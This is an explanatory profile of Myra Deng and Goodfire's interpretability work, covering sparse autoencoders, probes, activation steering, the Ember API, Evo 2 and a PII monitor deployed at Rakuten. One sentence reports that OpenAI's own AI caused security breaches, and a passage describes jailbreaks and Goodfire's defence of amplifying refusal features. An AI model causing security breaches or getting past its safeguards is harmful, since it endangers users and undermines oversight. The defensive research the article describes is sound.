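# Myra Deng: career path to Goodfire's founding team and work as head of product

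## Education, early career and the field Deng entered

Myra Deng is an engineer and the head of product at Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies the internal workings of AI models and builds tools from what it learns. Deng worked in quantitative finance, joined Goodfire in 2024 as a founding member of technical staff, and later took charge of turning its research into products. The company's research is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs.

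Deng's career is of interest mainly because few people have had this job. In a February 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, her colleague Mark Bissell said that the field was new and that hardly anyone had used it in production yet. Demand has grown since. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to find out how the company's own AI had caused security breaches.

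### Before Goodfire

Almost everything public about Deng's earlier career comes from one short directory entry, The Org's *Myra Deng*. According to that profile, Deng graduated summa cum laude from Columbia University with a Bachelor of Science in computer science. They interned as a software engineer at Google and at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. They worked as a quantitative software engineer and tech lead at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades on statistical models. The profile also lists a master's in computer science from Stanford, with a focus on AI, and work there as a course assistant for AI ethics in 2023.

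Only the Two Sigma job has a second source. The Latent Space host Shawn Wang introduced Deng as a former Two Sigma employee and mentioned having worked there too, and Deng asked whether they had overlapped. The directory entry is the only source for the job titles, the Columbia degree and honours, both internships and everything about Stanford. None of these claims is implausible for someone in Deng's position, but a few searches for university or NIST records did not confirm them.

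The entry also gives only one year, 2023, so it is unclear how long Deng stayed at Two Sigma or whether the job came before the Stanford degree or alongside it. It is also unclear whether Deng finished the degree, because The Org describes Deng in the same sentence as Goodfire's head of product and as a student "pursuing" the master's. Deng may have been studying part-time while running product, or someone may have updated the job title and left the rest unchanged.

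Deng's job as a course assistant in AI ethics is the item closest to Goodfire's subject. The profile does not identify the course, but one Stanford course from that year fits. According to Stanford's *Course Description*, students worked through case studies on fairness, justice and truth in AI, and applied recent techniques to detect and reduce algorithmic bias. They also learned methods for making current machine learning models more transparent and explainable, and derived formal results on the limits of such techniques. If this was the course, Deng helped teach a related subject about a year before joining an interpretability company. However, the match is a guess, and a course assistant's job is weak evidence of a research interest.

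Why Deng, an engineer from an investment firm, chose interpretability in 2024 is unknown. Searches found no statement from Deng linking their time in that classroom to Goodfire. In the Latent Space interview, Deng said that computational neuroscientists move to interpretability because they get full access to an artificial mind and can run as many experiments on it as they like, which nobody can do with a human brain. Deng did not explain their own move. Wang came close to the subject once, suggesting that interpretability might have uses in finance and that this would be "fun for our history", but Bissell took the question and talked about materials science.

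### Goodfire and its founders

Goodfire was about two months old when it published a funding announcement, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, under Deng's byline on 15 August 2024. Deng (2024) described the company as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose. Its stated purpose was to advance humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems.

The company has three founders. Eric Ho, the chief executive, had founded RippleMatch, a startup that used AI in recruiting. Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, had been RippleMatch's founding engineer and led its platform and machine learning teams. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, had been a senior research scientist at DeepMind, where he founded the mechanistic interpretability team. South Park Commons, a technologists' community that also invested in the company, lists the same three founders and year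 on its page *Goodfire*.

Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, dates Goodfire's founding to June 2024 and describes how Ho, Balsam and McGrath came together. Ho and Balsam both left RippleMatch in 2023, convinced that reducing the risks of AI was the most important problem they could work on. That December, Ho published an essay on LessWrong, a forum whose topics include AI risk. He argued that for-profit companies could grow much faster than non-profits, and that startups which solved short-term safety problems would be well placed to tackle the long-term ones. McGrath had written a document along similar lines, and the three connected over it. Accounts differ on when McGrath left Google. Contrary Research says he left in March 2024 to join South Park Commons, while his own profile, MATS's *Thomas McGrath*, lists him at DeepMind only until late 2023. The profile's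 date is probably more accurate, and March may be when he joined South Park Commons.

If safety research is to grow by selling products, as Ho argues, someone has to find out what customers will pay for, and product work like Deng's cannot be a sideline. Goodfire now describes its goal as AI that people can understand, debug and shape "like software", which requires ways to read and change a model's internals.

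### Reading and changing a model's internals

A language model processes text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. It turns each piece into a long list of numbers, then revises that list through many layers to predict what comes next. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations, and the vector $h$ denotes one such list.

Real vectors are long. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, a genetics paper, used activations from Evo 2, a model that reads DNA instead of text, and each vector had 4,096 numbers. Two are enough to show the mechanics, so take

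$$h = (3,\ 4).$$

Neither number necessarily means anything by itself, so researchers look for features. These are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a home address or a formal tone. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* also describes circuits, which combine features into algorithms.

One way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $h$ from those strengths:

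$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + c.$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes any use of features, which keeps most entries of $f$ at zero.

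Suppose an SAE has three features: "personal name" with direction $(1, 0)$, "formal tone" with direction $(0, 1)$ and "home address" with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Let the rows of its encoder be $(1, -1)$, $(-2, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and let $b$ and $c$ be zero. For $h = (3, 4)$, the encoder computes $3 - 4 = -1$, $-6 + 4 = -2$ and $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives $f = (0, 0, 5)$. The decoder multiplies the "home address" direction by 5 and recovers $(3, 4)$ exactly.

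Three parts "personal name" plus four parts "formal tone" also gives exactly $(3, 4)$. But those strengths add up to 7 instead of 5, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty would be 0.7 instead of 0.5. Training therefore favours the explanation that uses one feature, though the formula doesn't guarantee that this explanation is the true one.

Some SAEs replace the penalty with a hard limit and keep only the $k$ largest features for each input. The structural variant paper combined such a limit with several penalty terms and tried 31 settings, with 2,048 to 32,768 features in total and 4 to 128 active at once. *SAELGMDA*, a paper on predicting links between microbes and diseases, uses the same basic mathematics, with an encoder, a decoder and a penalised error, to compress data into fewer numbers. Interpretability researchers usually want more features than activations, so that each concept can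 have its own feature.

The features have numbers but no names. Bissell told Latent Space that the usual way to name one is to collect the inputs on which it takes its highest values and look for what they have in common. A person can do this for a handful of features, but Goodfire uses a language model to do it for tens of thousands.

A probe is a simpler tool for a narrower job. It is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and detects one property, such as the presence of personally identifiable information (PII), meaning names, addresses and the like. In its linear form it computes a score

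$$s = w \cdot h + c$$

and flags the input when $s$ is above zero. With $w = (1, 0.5)$ and $c = -4$, the example gives $3 + 2 - 4 = 1$, so the probe flags it. Researchers set $w$ and $c$ by training on examples that already carry the right answer. An SAE needs no such answers, which is convenient, but it also means nobody chooses which concepts come out.

An SAE probe combines the two methods. Deng described it to Latent Space as training classifiers on top of the SAE's features. The score becomes $v \cdot f + c$, and with $v = (0, 0, 0.6)$ and $c = -2$ it is again 1. Each weight applies to a named concept, so a person can see that the address feature triggered the flag. However, the probe can't use anything the SAE failed to capture, whereas a probe on raw activations can use any direction in $h$.

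*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages (viral DNA lodged in bacterial genomes), tested one feature of Evo 2 that earlier work had linked to prophages. The feature picked out the viral regions cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it averaged 0.636, against 0.680 for a neural network classifier that also used Evo 2. That is respectable for a feature nobody had trained for the task. The results also show that a feature's label summarizes where the feature tends to be active, and can be wrong about any particular case.

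SAEs and probes only read. Steering changes the model's behaviour while it runs, by adding to or editing its activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is a concept's direction and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. With the address direction and $\alpha = 5$, the example becomes $(6, 8)$ and the concept is twice as strong. With $\alpha = -5$ it becomes $(0, 0)$ and the concept is gone. The model then carries on computing from the altered vector. Its weights stay as they were, which is the difference from further training. Bissell compared it to changing the water that flows through the pipes and leaving the pipes alone.

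The example also shows why precise steering is hard. The address direction overlaps with the other two, so subtracting it reduced the first number from 3 to 0, and any later part of the network that relies on that number to detect personal names loses that signal too. In a more practical example, Bissell said that turning down whatever makes a model invent facts may also leave it unable to write fiction.

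### A dispute about the starting point

The case for SAEs rests on the belief that individual neurons, the single positions in $h$ or in the layers that produce it, are too muddled to read directly. In 2026 Goodfire's own researchers began to dispute this. One of them was Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher whose praise for the company Deng had quoted in 2024, before he joined. He went back to a neuron that responded to both cars and cats in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now argues the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both, and that researchers had mistaken a sensible detector for a muddled one.

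*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026), summarised the evidence that Goodfire offers for language models. Pruning 92% of neuron activations, starting with the weakest, raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single combination of context and reason for being active, and automatically written explanations of a neuron could predict its behaviour.

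Other researchers are unpersuaded, at least by Cammarata's post. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Their objections concern how far the result generalises more than the finding about cars and cats, and one reinterpreted neuron in an old image model is not much to generalise from. The language-model evidence is stronger, but low error after pruning shows only that few neurons matter at a time, not that people can understand them.

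SAEs were the method Goodfire was building on when Deng joined in 2024. In February 2026, Deng told Latent Space that much of the company's research was about what should come after them.

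## The founding team and Goodfire's first products, 2024 to 2025

Deng joined Goodfire in the summer of 2024, within the company's first three months. The exact date is not public. The earliest record of Deng at the company is the seed funding announcement of 15 August 2024, which Deng signed as "Founding Member of Technical Staff". Startups give this kind of title to early employees who build the product, and Deng was not one of Goodfire's three founders.

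Deng told Latent Space in February 2026 that they had done "a wide range of things from the very beginning", including finding the office. The transcript attributes this sentence to Wang, but the words must be Deng's because the speaker describes being on Goodfire's technical staff. Wang remembered the office having room for 200 people when the company had about ten, and Deng agreed that it had been very empty for a while.

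Lightspeed Venture Partners led the $7 million seed round, which Goodfire planned to spend on hiring and on its core technology. In the announcement, Deng wrote that interpretability could reduce the need for expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting, the two usual ways to change how a model behaves. When Deng later judged Goodfire's first API by much the same standard, it fell short.

### The research preview

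Goodfire released its first product, a chat interface to Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B, on 25 September 2024. The interface showed which of the model's features had contributed most to a reply and let the user turn them up or down. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* lists McGrath, Balsam, Deng and Ho as authors. According to a note, McGrath conceived and led the research, and the Goodfire team as a whole helped implement it and write it up. The note does not specify what Deng contributed.

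The preview had to solve a practical problem. An SAE never rebuilds a model's activations perfectly, so a model that ran on the rebuilt version would pick up errors unrelated to the edit. Goodfire therefore kept the part that the SAE had missed, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$, and added it back after changing the feature strengths from $f$ to $f'$:

$$h' = W_{\text{dec}}f' + c + \varepsilon.$$

If the three-feature SAE from the earlier example instead receives $h = (3,\ 4.5)$, the "home address" feature has strength 5.4, the decoder returns $(3.24,\ 4.32)$, and the missing part is $(-0.24,\ 0.18)$. Doubling the feature changes the decoder's output to $(6.48,\ 8.64)$, and adding back the missing part gives $(6.24,\ 8.82)$. The edit moves the activations along the address direction and leaves everything else unchanged.

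Goodfire trained the SAE on a million real conversations with chatbots. SAEs trained on ordinary web text also had interesting features, but those features transferred less well to chat. The team suspected that many features that control a model's style are active on the special markers that separate speakers, which web text lacks.

Even with the better SAE, some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar did little or nothing. One possible reason is that the model spreads a concept over several layers, so an SAE at one layer captures only part of it. The team also found "echo" features, near-duplicates that respond to similar inputs. Turning up one of them usually produced a behaviour, but suppressing that behaviour often required turning down several.

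### Ember

Ember followed on 23 December 2024. It was an application programming interface (API) that let developers' own software send requests to models Goodfire hosted, namely Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) wrote that, to their knowledge, the 70B model was the most capable open model with interpretability tools. Deng is the fifth of nine authors on that post.

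Goodfire's tutorial for an earlier version of the software, running on Llama 3 8B, shows how a request worked. The user searches for features related to pirates and gets five results, from "Pirate-related language and themes" to the less obvious "Mischievous behavior and troublemaking". The user picks the first and sets its strength to 0.8. According to Goodfire's reference pages, strengths typically run from −1 to 1. In the default mode, this setting adds a fixed amount to the feature's activation. When the user sends an ordinary greeting, the edited model replies in a pirate voice and says, "I'm a pirate-themed pirate, but I donated me ship".

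Ember kept this procedure and added ways to avoid guessing. Goodfire's *Quickstart* describes Auto Steer, which takes a short description of the desired behaviour and automatically chooses the features and their strengths. Users could also supply paired examples of good and bad replies, and the software would find the features that distinguished them. Edits could be conditional; for example, a joke feature could turn on only when the model was already talking like a pirate. Contrary Research reported prices of $1.90 per million tokens for the large model and $0.35 for the small one, and a limit of 30 Auto Steer requests a minute, compared with 1,000 for simple searches.

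The tutorial also contains a mistake that Goodfire let stand. With a joke feature turned up to 0.5, the model made puns about the Moon and then put it about 2,000 miles from Earth. The real distance is about 239,000 miles. A model this small might have made the same error without steering, so the example proves little by itself, but McGrath and colleagues found the same problem when they varied the strength on the 70B model. They asked it about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a pirate feature:

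| Strength | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech |
| 0.6 | Full pirate style; most facts right, but the galaxy's size wrong |
| 1.0 | Many facts wrong, with figures in nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim wrong |

The style changed fully at a steering strength of about 0.5, so the model gave pirate-style answers with some correct astronomy only within a narrow range. McGrath and colleagues did not know how steering damages a model's recall of facts.

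They had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rate from 0 to 100 whether each reply was coherent and sounded like a pirate. The reply at 1.4 still scored high because the ratings didn't cover factual accuracy. They acknowledged this and concluded that people still need to read the outputs. Ignoring accuracy is a serious weakness in a measure of steering, since a developer who relied on the score alone would have chosen a setting at which the model was wrong about everything.

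Goodfire's launch post also described two practical uses. One was blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. When Ember detected a jailbreak pattern, it turned up the model's feature for refusing requests. Goodfire tested this on prompts from StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak dataset, and reported that it made the model drastically more robust without affecting performance, speed or cost.

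The claim about performance is hard to reconcile with *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues also made a model more resistant to jailbreaks by amplifying refusal features, but found a basic tension between these safety gains and the model's general abilities. Goodfire's edit was conditional, so it should leave most ordinary requests unaffected if the detector rarely mistakes them for attacks.

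The other use was classification. Goodfire built a small decision tree that classified the sentiment of financial text using three features of Llama 3.1 8B: "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". Its accuracy was modest, at 75% with little tuning, but a person can read the whole tree and see why it gave a particular answer.

According to McGrath and colleagues, steering works better with narrow, sparse SAEs from the middle of the model, while classifiers probably do better with broad ones from early or late layers. Ember used the same SAE for both, so Goodfire had to compromise between users who wanted steering and users who wanted classification.

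### Releasing the SAEs

On 10 January 2025, Goodfire released the SAEs behind Ember for anyone to download. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* lists Deng as the fifth of six authors. The SAE for the 8B model reads layer 19 and has an average of 91 features active at a time. The SAE for the 70B model reads layer 50 and has an average of 121. Both layers are a little past the middle of their models.

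The team again used a language model to evaluate steering. They steered the models towards behaviours such as pirate speech, melancholy and anxiety, and gave them greetings, creative writing tasks and factual questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each reply from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance. Neither criterion measures accuracy, so this test probably had the same weakness that the Andromeda replies had exposed a few weeks earlier.

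Goodfire removed about 30% of the 8B model's features and 3.5% of the 70B model's from Ember. These included harmful features and dead ones, which never activate. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes from the chat data. Safety researchers could ask for the full set of features.

### Deng's verdict on steering

In the Latent Space interview, Deng said that Goodfire had tried steering with its first API and found that it "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". Deng did not name the API but must have meant Ember or the trial version before it. Deng came close to retracting the hope in the seed announcement, despite having strong commercial reasons to describe the results more favorably.

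An outside test supports Deng's view of prompting. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to steer a Llama model with SAE features, got better results than the earlier benchmark AxBench had suggested were possible, but a plain instruction in the prompt still worked better. This is not surprising for something like pirate speech, which a user can simply ask for.

Deng said the team "went back to the drawing board" to work out how steering could beat these methods. They named two Goodfire researchers, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Atticus Geiger, who had spent a lot of time on the question. Bissell described a paper by Lubana and others which found that steering and prompting have closely related effects. The paper used steering experiments to predict how many examples of bad behaviour a prompt would need to jailbreak a model. If the two methods are that close, steering may have to be more precise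 or convenient than prompting, because it won't be more powerful.

Deng did not want steering to be "only useful for stylistic things". They said that something like expert legal reasoning would need much more sophisticated interventions and breakthroughs in learning algorithms. This helps explain why Goodfire later turned its attention towards training.

### Health institutions and Evo 2

By Deng's account, Goodfire's work in science began almost by accident. Health institutions got in touch when the company was about three months old, probably around September 2024. They had trained capable models and wanted to know what the models were doing. Goodfire had only a few staff, none of whom had a healthcare background or had used such models. When Wang suggested that the institutions had heard of Goodfire on a podcast, Deng went along with it, though they may have been joking.

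Deng did not name the institutions. Goodfire's first published work of this kind was with Arc Institute, a nonprofit biology research organisation, on the DNA model Evo 2. It appeared on 20 February 2025, and a partnership with Mayo Clinic followed later that year.

Evo 2 learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, with no labels for what any stretch did. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, which lists Deng fourth of seven authors, describes an SAE trained on the model's layer 26. The SAE kept a fixed number of features per batch of inputs, so a complicated stretch of DNA could use more of them than a simple one. Its training data was a billion letters, half from organisms such as bacteria and half from organisms such as plants and animals.

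Naming the features was harder than with Llama, because nobody can look at a string of DNA letters and see what it is about. The team worked from known biology instead. It took stretches of DNA that contained a known structure, such as a gene, and looked for features that were more active there than elsewhere. It then scored many of the matches with a version of the F1 score, which combines two quantities:

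$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the feature's active positions that lie inside the structure. Recall, $R$, is the share of known structures where the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 letters, 800 of them inside genes, and is active in 6 of the 10 known genes. Then $P = 0.8$, $R = 0.6$ and $F_1 \approx 0.69$. A feature that was active everywhere would have perfect recall but poor precision, which would lower its $F_1$.

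Brixi, Durrant and colleagues reported matches at several levels in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Some features marked genes, and others marked the coils and sheets that proteins fold into, even though the model was trained only on DNA. One feature responded more strongly to mutations that severely damage a human gene than to milder ones. The team also used features for exons and introns, the coding and non-coding parts of a gene, to annotate the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. Because mammoths are closely related to living elephants, this tested the features on a new genome more than on unfamiliar biology.

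The most informative experiment tested the prophage feature. It was active on viral DNA in the bacterium *E. coli*, and also on CRISPR spacers, the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. The feature still activated when the researchers replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences that matched no virus. Brixi and colleagues inferred that Evo 2 had learned to associate spacers with viruses, rather than just memorising viral sequences. The result also means that the feature responds to some DNA that isn't viral, which may be one reason a prophage feature was noisy in some genomes in the LAMBDA benchmark.

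Deng is an author of both the scientific paper and the company post. The preprint lists Deng first among four Goodfire researchers, but the four are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't indicate who contributed more. It lists Balsam, Ho and McGrath separately as senior contributors. The full citation for the final version in *Nature*, given in Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, also includes Deng.

Deng took the early health work as evidence that interpretability carries over well between fields, and said the team had not needed to learn much. The Evo 2 project supports her first claim, since Goodfire reused the methods it had developed on language models. But to find out what the features meant, Goodfire needed existing genome annotations and close work with Arc's scientists.

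Steering could matter more for Evo 2 than for Llama, because users can't prompt a DNA model in plain English. Goodfire reported only "early signs of life" and said steering Evo 2 was considerably more complex. The successful designs Arc Institute described a year later came from other methods. Fine-tuning produced bacteria-killing viruses, with 16 of the 285 tested designs working. Pairing Evo 2 with other predictive models produced designs for controlling how accessible stretches of DNA are.

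### The Series A

On 17 April 2025 Goodfire announced a $50 million Series A round led by Menlo Ventures. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc Institute, credited Goodfire's tools with extracting new biological concepts from Evo 2. Goodfire's blog index lists Ho as the author of the announcement, but the page itself carries Deng's name, so it is unclear who wrote it.

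The money was for research and Ember, which Goodfire then called its flagship platform. By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated, or begun phasing out, its SAE demo interface and API.

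## Head of product: from research to deployed systems

By February 2026 Deng was Goodfire's head of product, though it is unclear when they took the title. Deng may have added the role to their earlier one rather than left it, since they told Latent Space that they were still a member of technical staff. Goodfire had just over 40 employees at the time, and Bissell said that people across the team switched between roles.

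Deng called product "a bit of a weird role these days". They said a lot of the job is applying Goodfire's research to the most important real-world problems and turning the result into a repeatable platform or product, which means working across the engineering and research teams. Deng also explains to outsiders what interpretability is and what it is good for. They were fairly candid in the interview about what had failed, even though the interview was part of that duty and they had reason to flatter Goodfire's work.

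### How customers' problems become research

Deng told Latent Space co-host Vibhu Sapra that Goodfire decides what to work on by first learning from customers and researchers at other labs what isn't working in machine learning today. It applies the best current methods to those problems and sees where the methods fail. The team bases its research agenda on those failures and tries to make progress on the research and the real problem together. McGrath also spends a lot of time talking to customers.

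Steering went through this loop when it turned out weaker than prompting. SAEs did too, after they disappointed Goodfire in detection tasks.

This approach is biased toward failures that customers can see, such as a leaked address, because customers are less likely to ask about a flaw that nobody has noticed. Talking to other labs may correct some of this bias.

### The Rakuten deployment

The best-documented example is Goodfire's work for Rakuten, a large Japanese e-commerce company. Deng said Rakuten uses Goodfire's technology to monitor its language models and agents as they run, and to detect users' private information, such as PII, so that Rakuten doesn't pass it on. The system checks all user queries every day. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) calls it the first known enterprise use of SAEs to guard a language model.

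Bissell listed the constraints. Rakuten could not let anyone train on its customers' real PII, so Goodfire had to train on synthetic text and hope that the result would carry over to real messages. The system had to work in English and Japanese, and the way the model splits Japanese text into tokens caused many bugs. It also had to label every token, so that if a customer wrote "send it to Keiko Mori at 4-2 Sakura Street", Rakuten could remove the name and address and keep the rest. With a classifier that only flagged the sentence, Rakuten would have to block all of it or pass all of it on.

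According to the report, the method also had to use little enough compute to run on every interaction, and it needed very high recall because a missed address is worse than a false alarm.

Goodfire used a "sidecar", a small model that runs in parallel with the one that answers the user. The sidecar is Llama 3.1 8B, and the system works as follows:

1. It splits a message into overlapping chunks of up to 128 tokens and runs each through the sidecar once.
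2. It collects the activations $h$ for each token at the end of layer 12, which are 4,096 numbers.
3. An SAE encoder turns these into 32,768 features and keeps only the strongest.
4. A classifier labels the token as a personal name, address, phone number, email address or none of these.

The raw probe that Goodfire tested for comparison skips the third step:

$$p_{\text{raw}} = \mathrm{clf}(h), \qquad p_{\text{SAE}} = \mathrm{clf}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h)\big).$$

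The system has no use for the SAE's decoder, since it only reads the model and never steers it.

Goodfire tested the probes on synthetic text like the training set, a mixture that included synthetic text closer to Rakuten's format, and real production messages. It counted a detection as exact if the probe marked precisely the right tokens, and as partial if it marked at least half of them as any kind of PII. For example, a probe that marks four of the six tokens in an address gets a partial match but lets two tokens through. Exact matching is therefore closer to what Rakuten needs, although it also penalises a probe for marking an extra token, which doesn't leak any PII.

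| Alternative | How it compared with the SAE probe |
|---|---|
| Probe on raw activations | Worse, and much less robust on real messages |
| Attention probes, which combine information across tokens | Better than the raw probe on real messages, but still worse than the SAE probe |
| DeBERTa, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task | Equal recall on exact matches, better on partial ones |
| The same Llama model, prompted to find PII | $F_1$ of 51%, against 96% |
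| GPT-5 Mini, prompted to find PII | Similar accuracy at about 10 times the cost |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted to find PII | Similar accuracy at about 500 times the cost |

Goodfire's customer story puts the smallest saving at 15 times instead of 10, a discrepancy that hardly matters.

In the last three rows, a language model reads each message and writes out its verdict, a method engineers call "LLM as a judge". Sapra said that a judge means hosting a separate model and waiting for a second call, and Bissell agreed that a probe adds almost no delay. Rakuten's system doesn't quite fit that description, because the sidecar is itself a second model. The saving comes from using a smaller model. A judge generally has to be large to do this job well, whereas the probe works well with a small model that reads the message and writes nothing. The 51% score shows how much the probe contributes, since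 Llama's activations clearly held information about names and addresses that prompting failed to bring out.

For PII alone, Rakuten could probably have used the fine-tuned DeBERTa model at lower cost without losing any recall. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is better in some settings, but argues for probes because a company usually wants to detect many things. New probes can share the same pass through the sidecar with almost no extra computation, and adding one leaves the others unchanged. A fine-tuned model needs further training for each new category and may get worse at the old ones. This is a good argument for a repeatable platform, which Deng is supposed to produce, but the published experiments cover only PII.

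Goodfire also argues that people can inspect an SAE probe's features to check that the probe relies on something sensible. The company's first look at the features was encouraging, but the report doesn't include those results.

Deng is the second of the report's twelve authors, who come from both companies. This is good evidence that Deng was involved, but the role could have been anything from managing the partnership to building classifiers.

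### Raw activations or SAE features?

Deng told Latent Space that Goodfire first tried SAE probes for detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and PII, but that in many cases probes on raw activations seemed to do better, which Deng found a bit surprising. If an SAE separates a model's concepts cleanly, a classifier should work better on the SAE's features than on raw activations. Deng was "not down on SAEs at all", but said that their features had proved less clean and accurate than expected when judged by real-world performance.

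Bissell then pointed out that the SAE approach had generalised best in the PII work. Deng agreed that it had worked well at Rakuten and attributed this to a noisier data set. They said SAEs had not had the same advantage where Goodfire had good data.

Earlier research supports Deng's general remark. Goodfire's report cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which found that SAE features do not usually outperform raw activations. It also cites two studies in which SAE features performed worse on unfamiliar data. At Rakuten, however, the SAE probes did better in nearly every experiment, and Goodfire says it was surprised they did better at all.

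Goodfire's choice of classifiers may have favoured the SAE, though two other results count against this. It used a random forest for the SAE probe and XGBoost for the raw probe. Both are collections of decision trees, which usually split on one number at a time. That suits SAE features, where one number can stand for one concept, better than raw activations, where a concept is spread over many numbers. But Goodfire also tried logistic regression, which weighs all the numbers together, and it did worse than XGBoost on raw activations. The attention probes, which don't have this limitation either, also did worse than the SAE probe.

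Deng's explanation, noisy data, is only partly confirmed by the report. Goodfire deliberately corrupted between 1% and 50% of the training data by giving PII the wrong type, such as calling a phone number an address, and found that SAE probes held up better. However, label noise is not among the four explanations that the report offers for the difference from earlier studies:

- The gap between synthetic and real messages may have been larger than the gaps in earlier studies.
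- Goodfire's SAE had 8 features for every activation, where most earlier ones had 32. Larger SAEs tend to split one concept into several features, which may make it harder to generalise from a small training set.
- The probes labelled single tokens instead of whole prompts.
- Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

The first explanation is incomplete, because even on test data that resembled the training data, SAE probes beat raw ones in Japanese and in mixed text, though not in English alone. Japanese may matter, but the Japanese test also used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, with 32 features per activation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

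Deng may have used "noisier" loosely, for data that was imperfect in several ways. A raw probe can rely on a direction that happens to correlate with a quirk of machine-written training text. The SAE had learned its features from ordinary web text before Goodfire added any PII labels, so the classifier could fit fewer accidental patterns. That restriction would help when the training data is poor and hurt when it is good, which is roughly the pattern Deng described.

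### Reading neurons directly

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the October 2026 essay in which Cammarata reinterpreted the car-and-cat neuron, also covers language models. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on the 90% figure, which depends on what counts as one job.

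*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with experiments on a newer Qwen model. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, replacing it with a simulation based on its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Deng is not an author of either text.

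Potts and Hilton had doubted the essay in general terms, and later critics tested or refined its claim. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in prediction error within the 2.9% that Tigges and colleagues had reported. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Larger models are therefore sparser, but explaining one of their outputs neuron by neuron means examining far more neurons.

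Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts part of the claim. Superposition means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Linsefors doubts that it occurs in the neurons, but expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and updates. The Rakuten SAE read the residual stream, so if Linsefors is right, Goodfire could be right about neurons and still need SAEs, or something better, for products like that one.

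### Partners in science, and the partners Deng wanted

Most of Goodfire's named science partnerships are in biology. The company announced a genomic medicine collaboration on 9 September 2025, presumably the one with Mayo Clinic. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser, the work with Mayo produced EVEE, a free resource built on Evo 2. EVEE offers predictions and possible mechanisms for 4.2 million genetic variants in ClinVar, a public database, as research results rather than diagnoses.

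Bissell told Latent Space about Prima Mente, a startup that works on neurodegenerative disease. Goodfire applied its methods to models that Prima Mente had been training and, he said, found new biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. He also mentioned work in materials science but did not name a partner.

Deng's part in these projects is unclear. When Sapra asked what partners Goodfire was looking for, Deng offered to cover everything outside the life sciences and left the life sciences to Bissell, who had been working on the scientific discovery team. Deng did say of healthcare in general that a doctor who uses a model to predict a rare disease would probably want an explanation they can understand, and that the lack of one holds back the use of such models on real patients.

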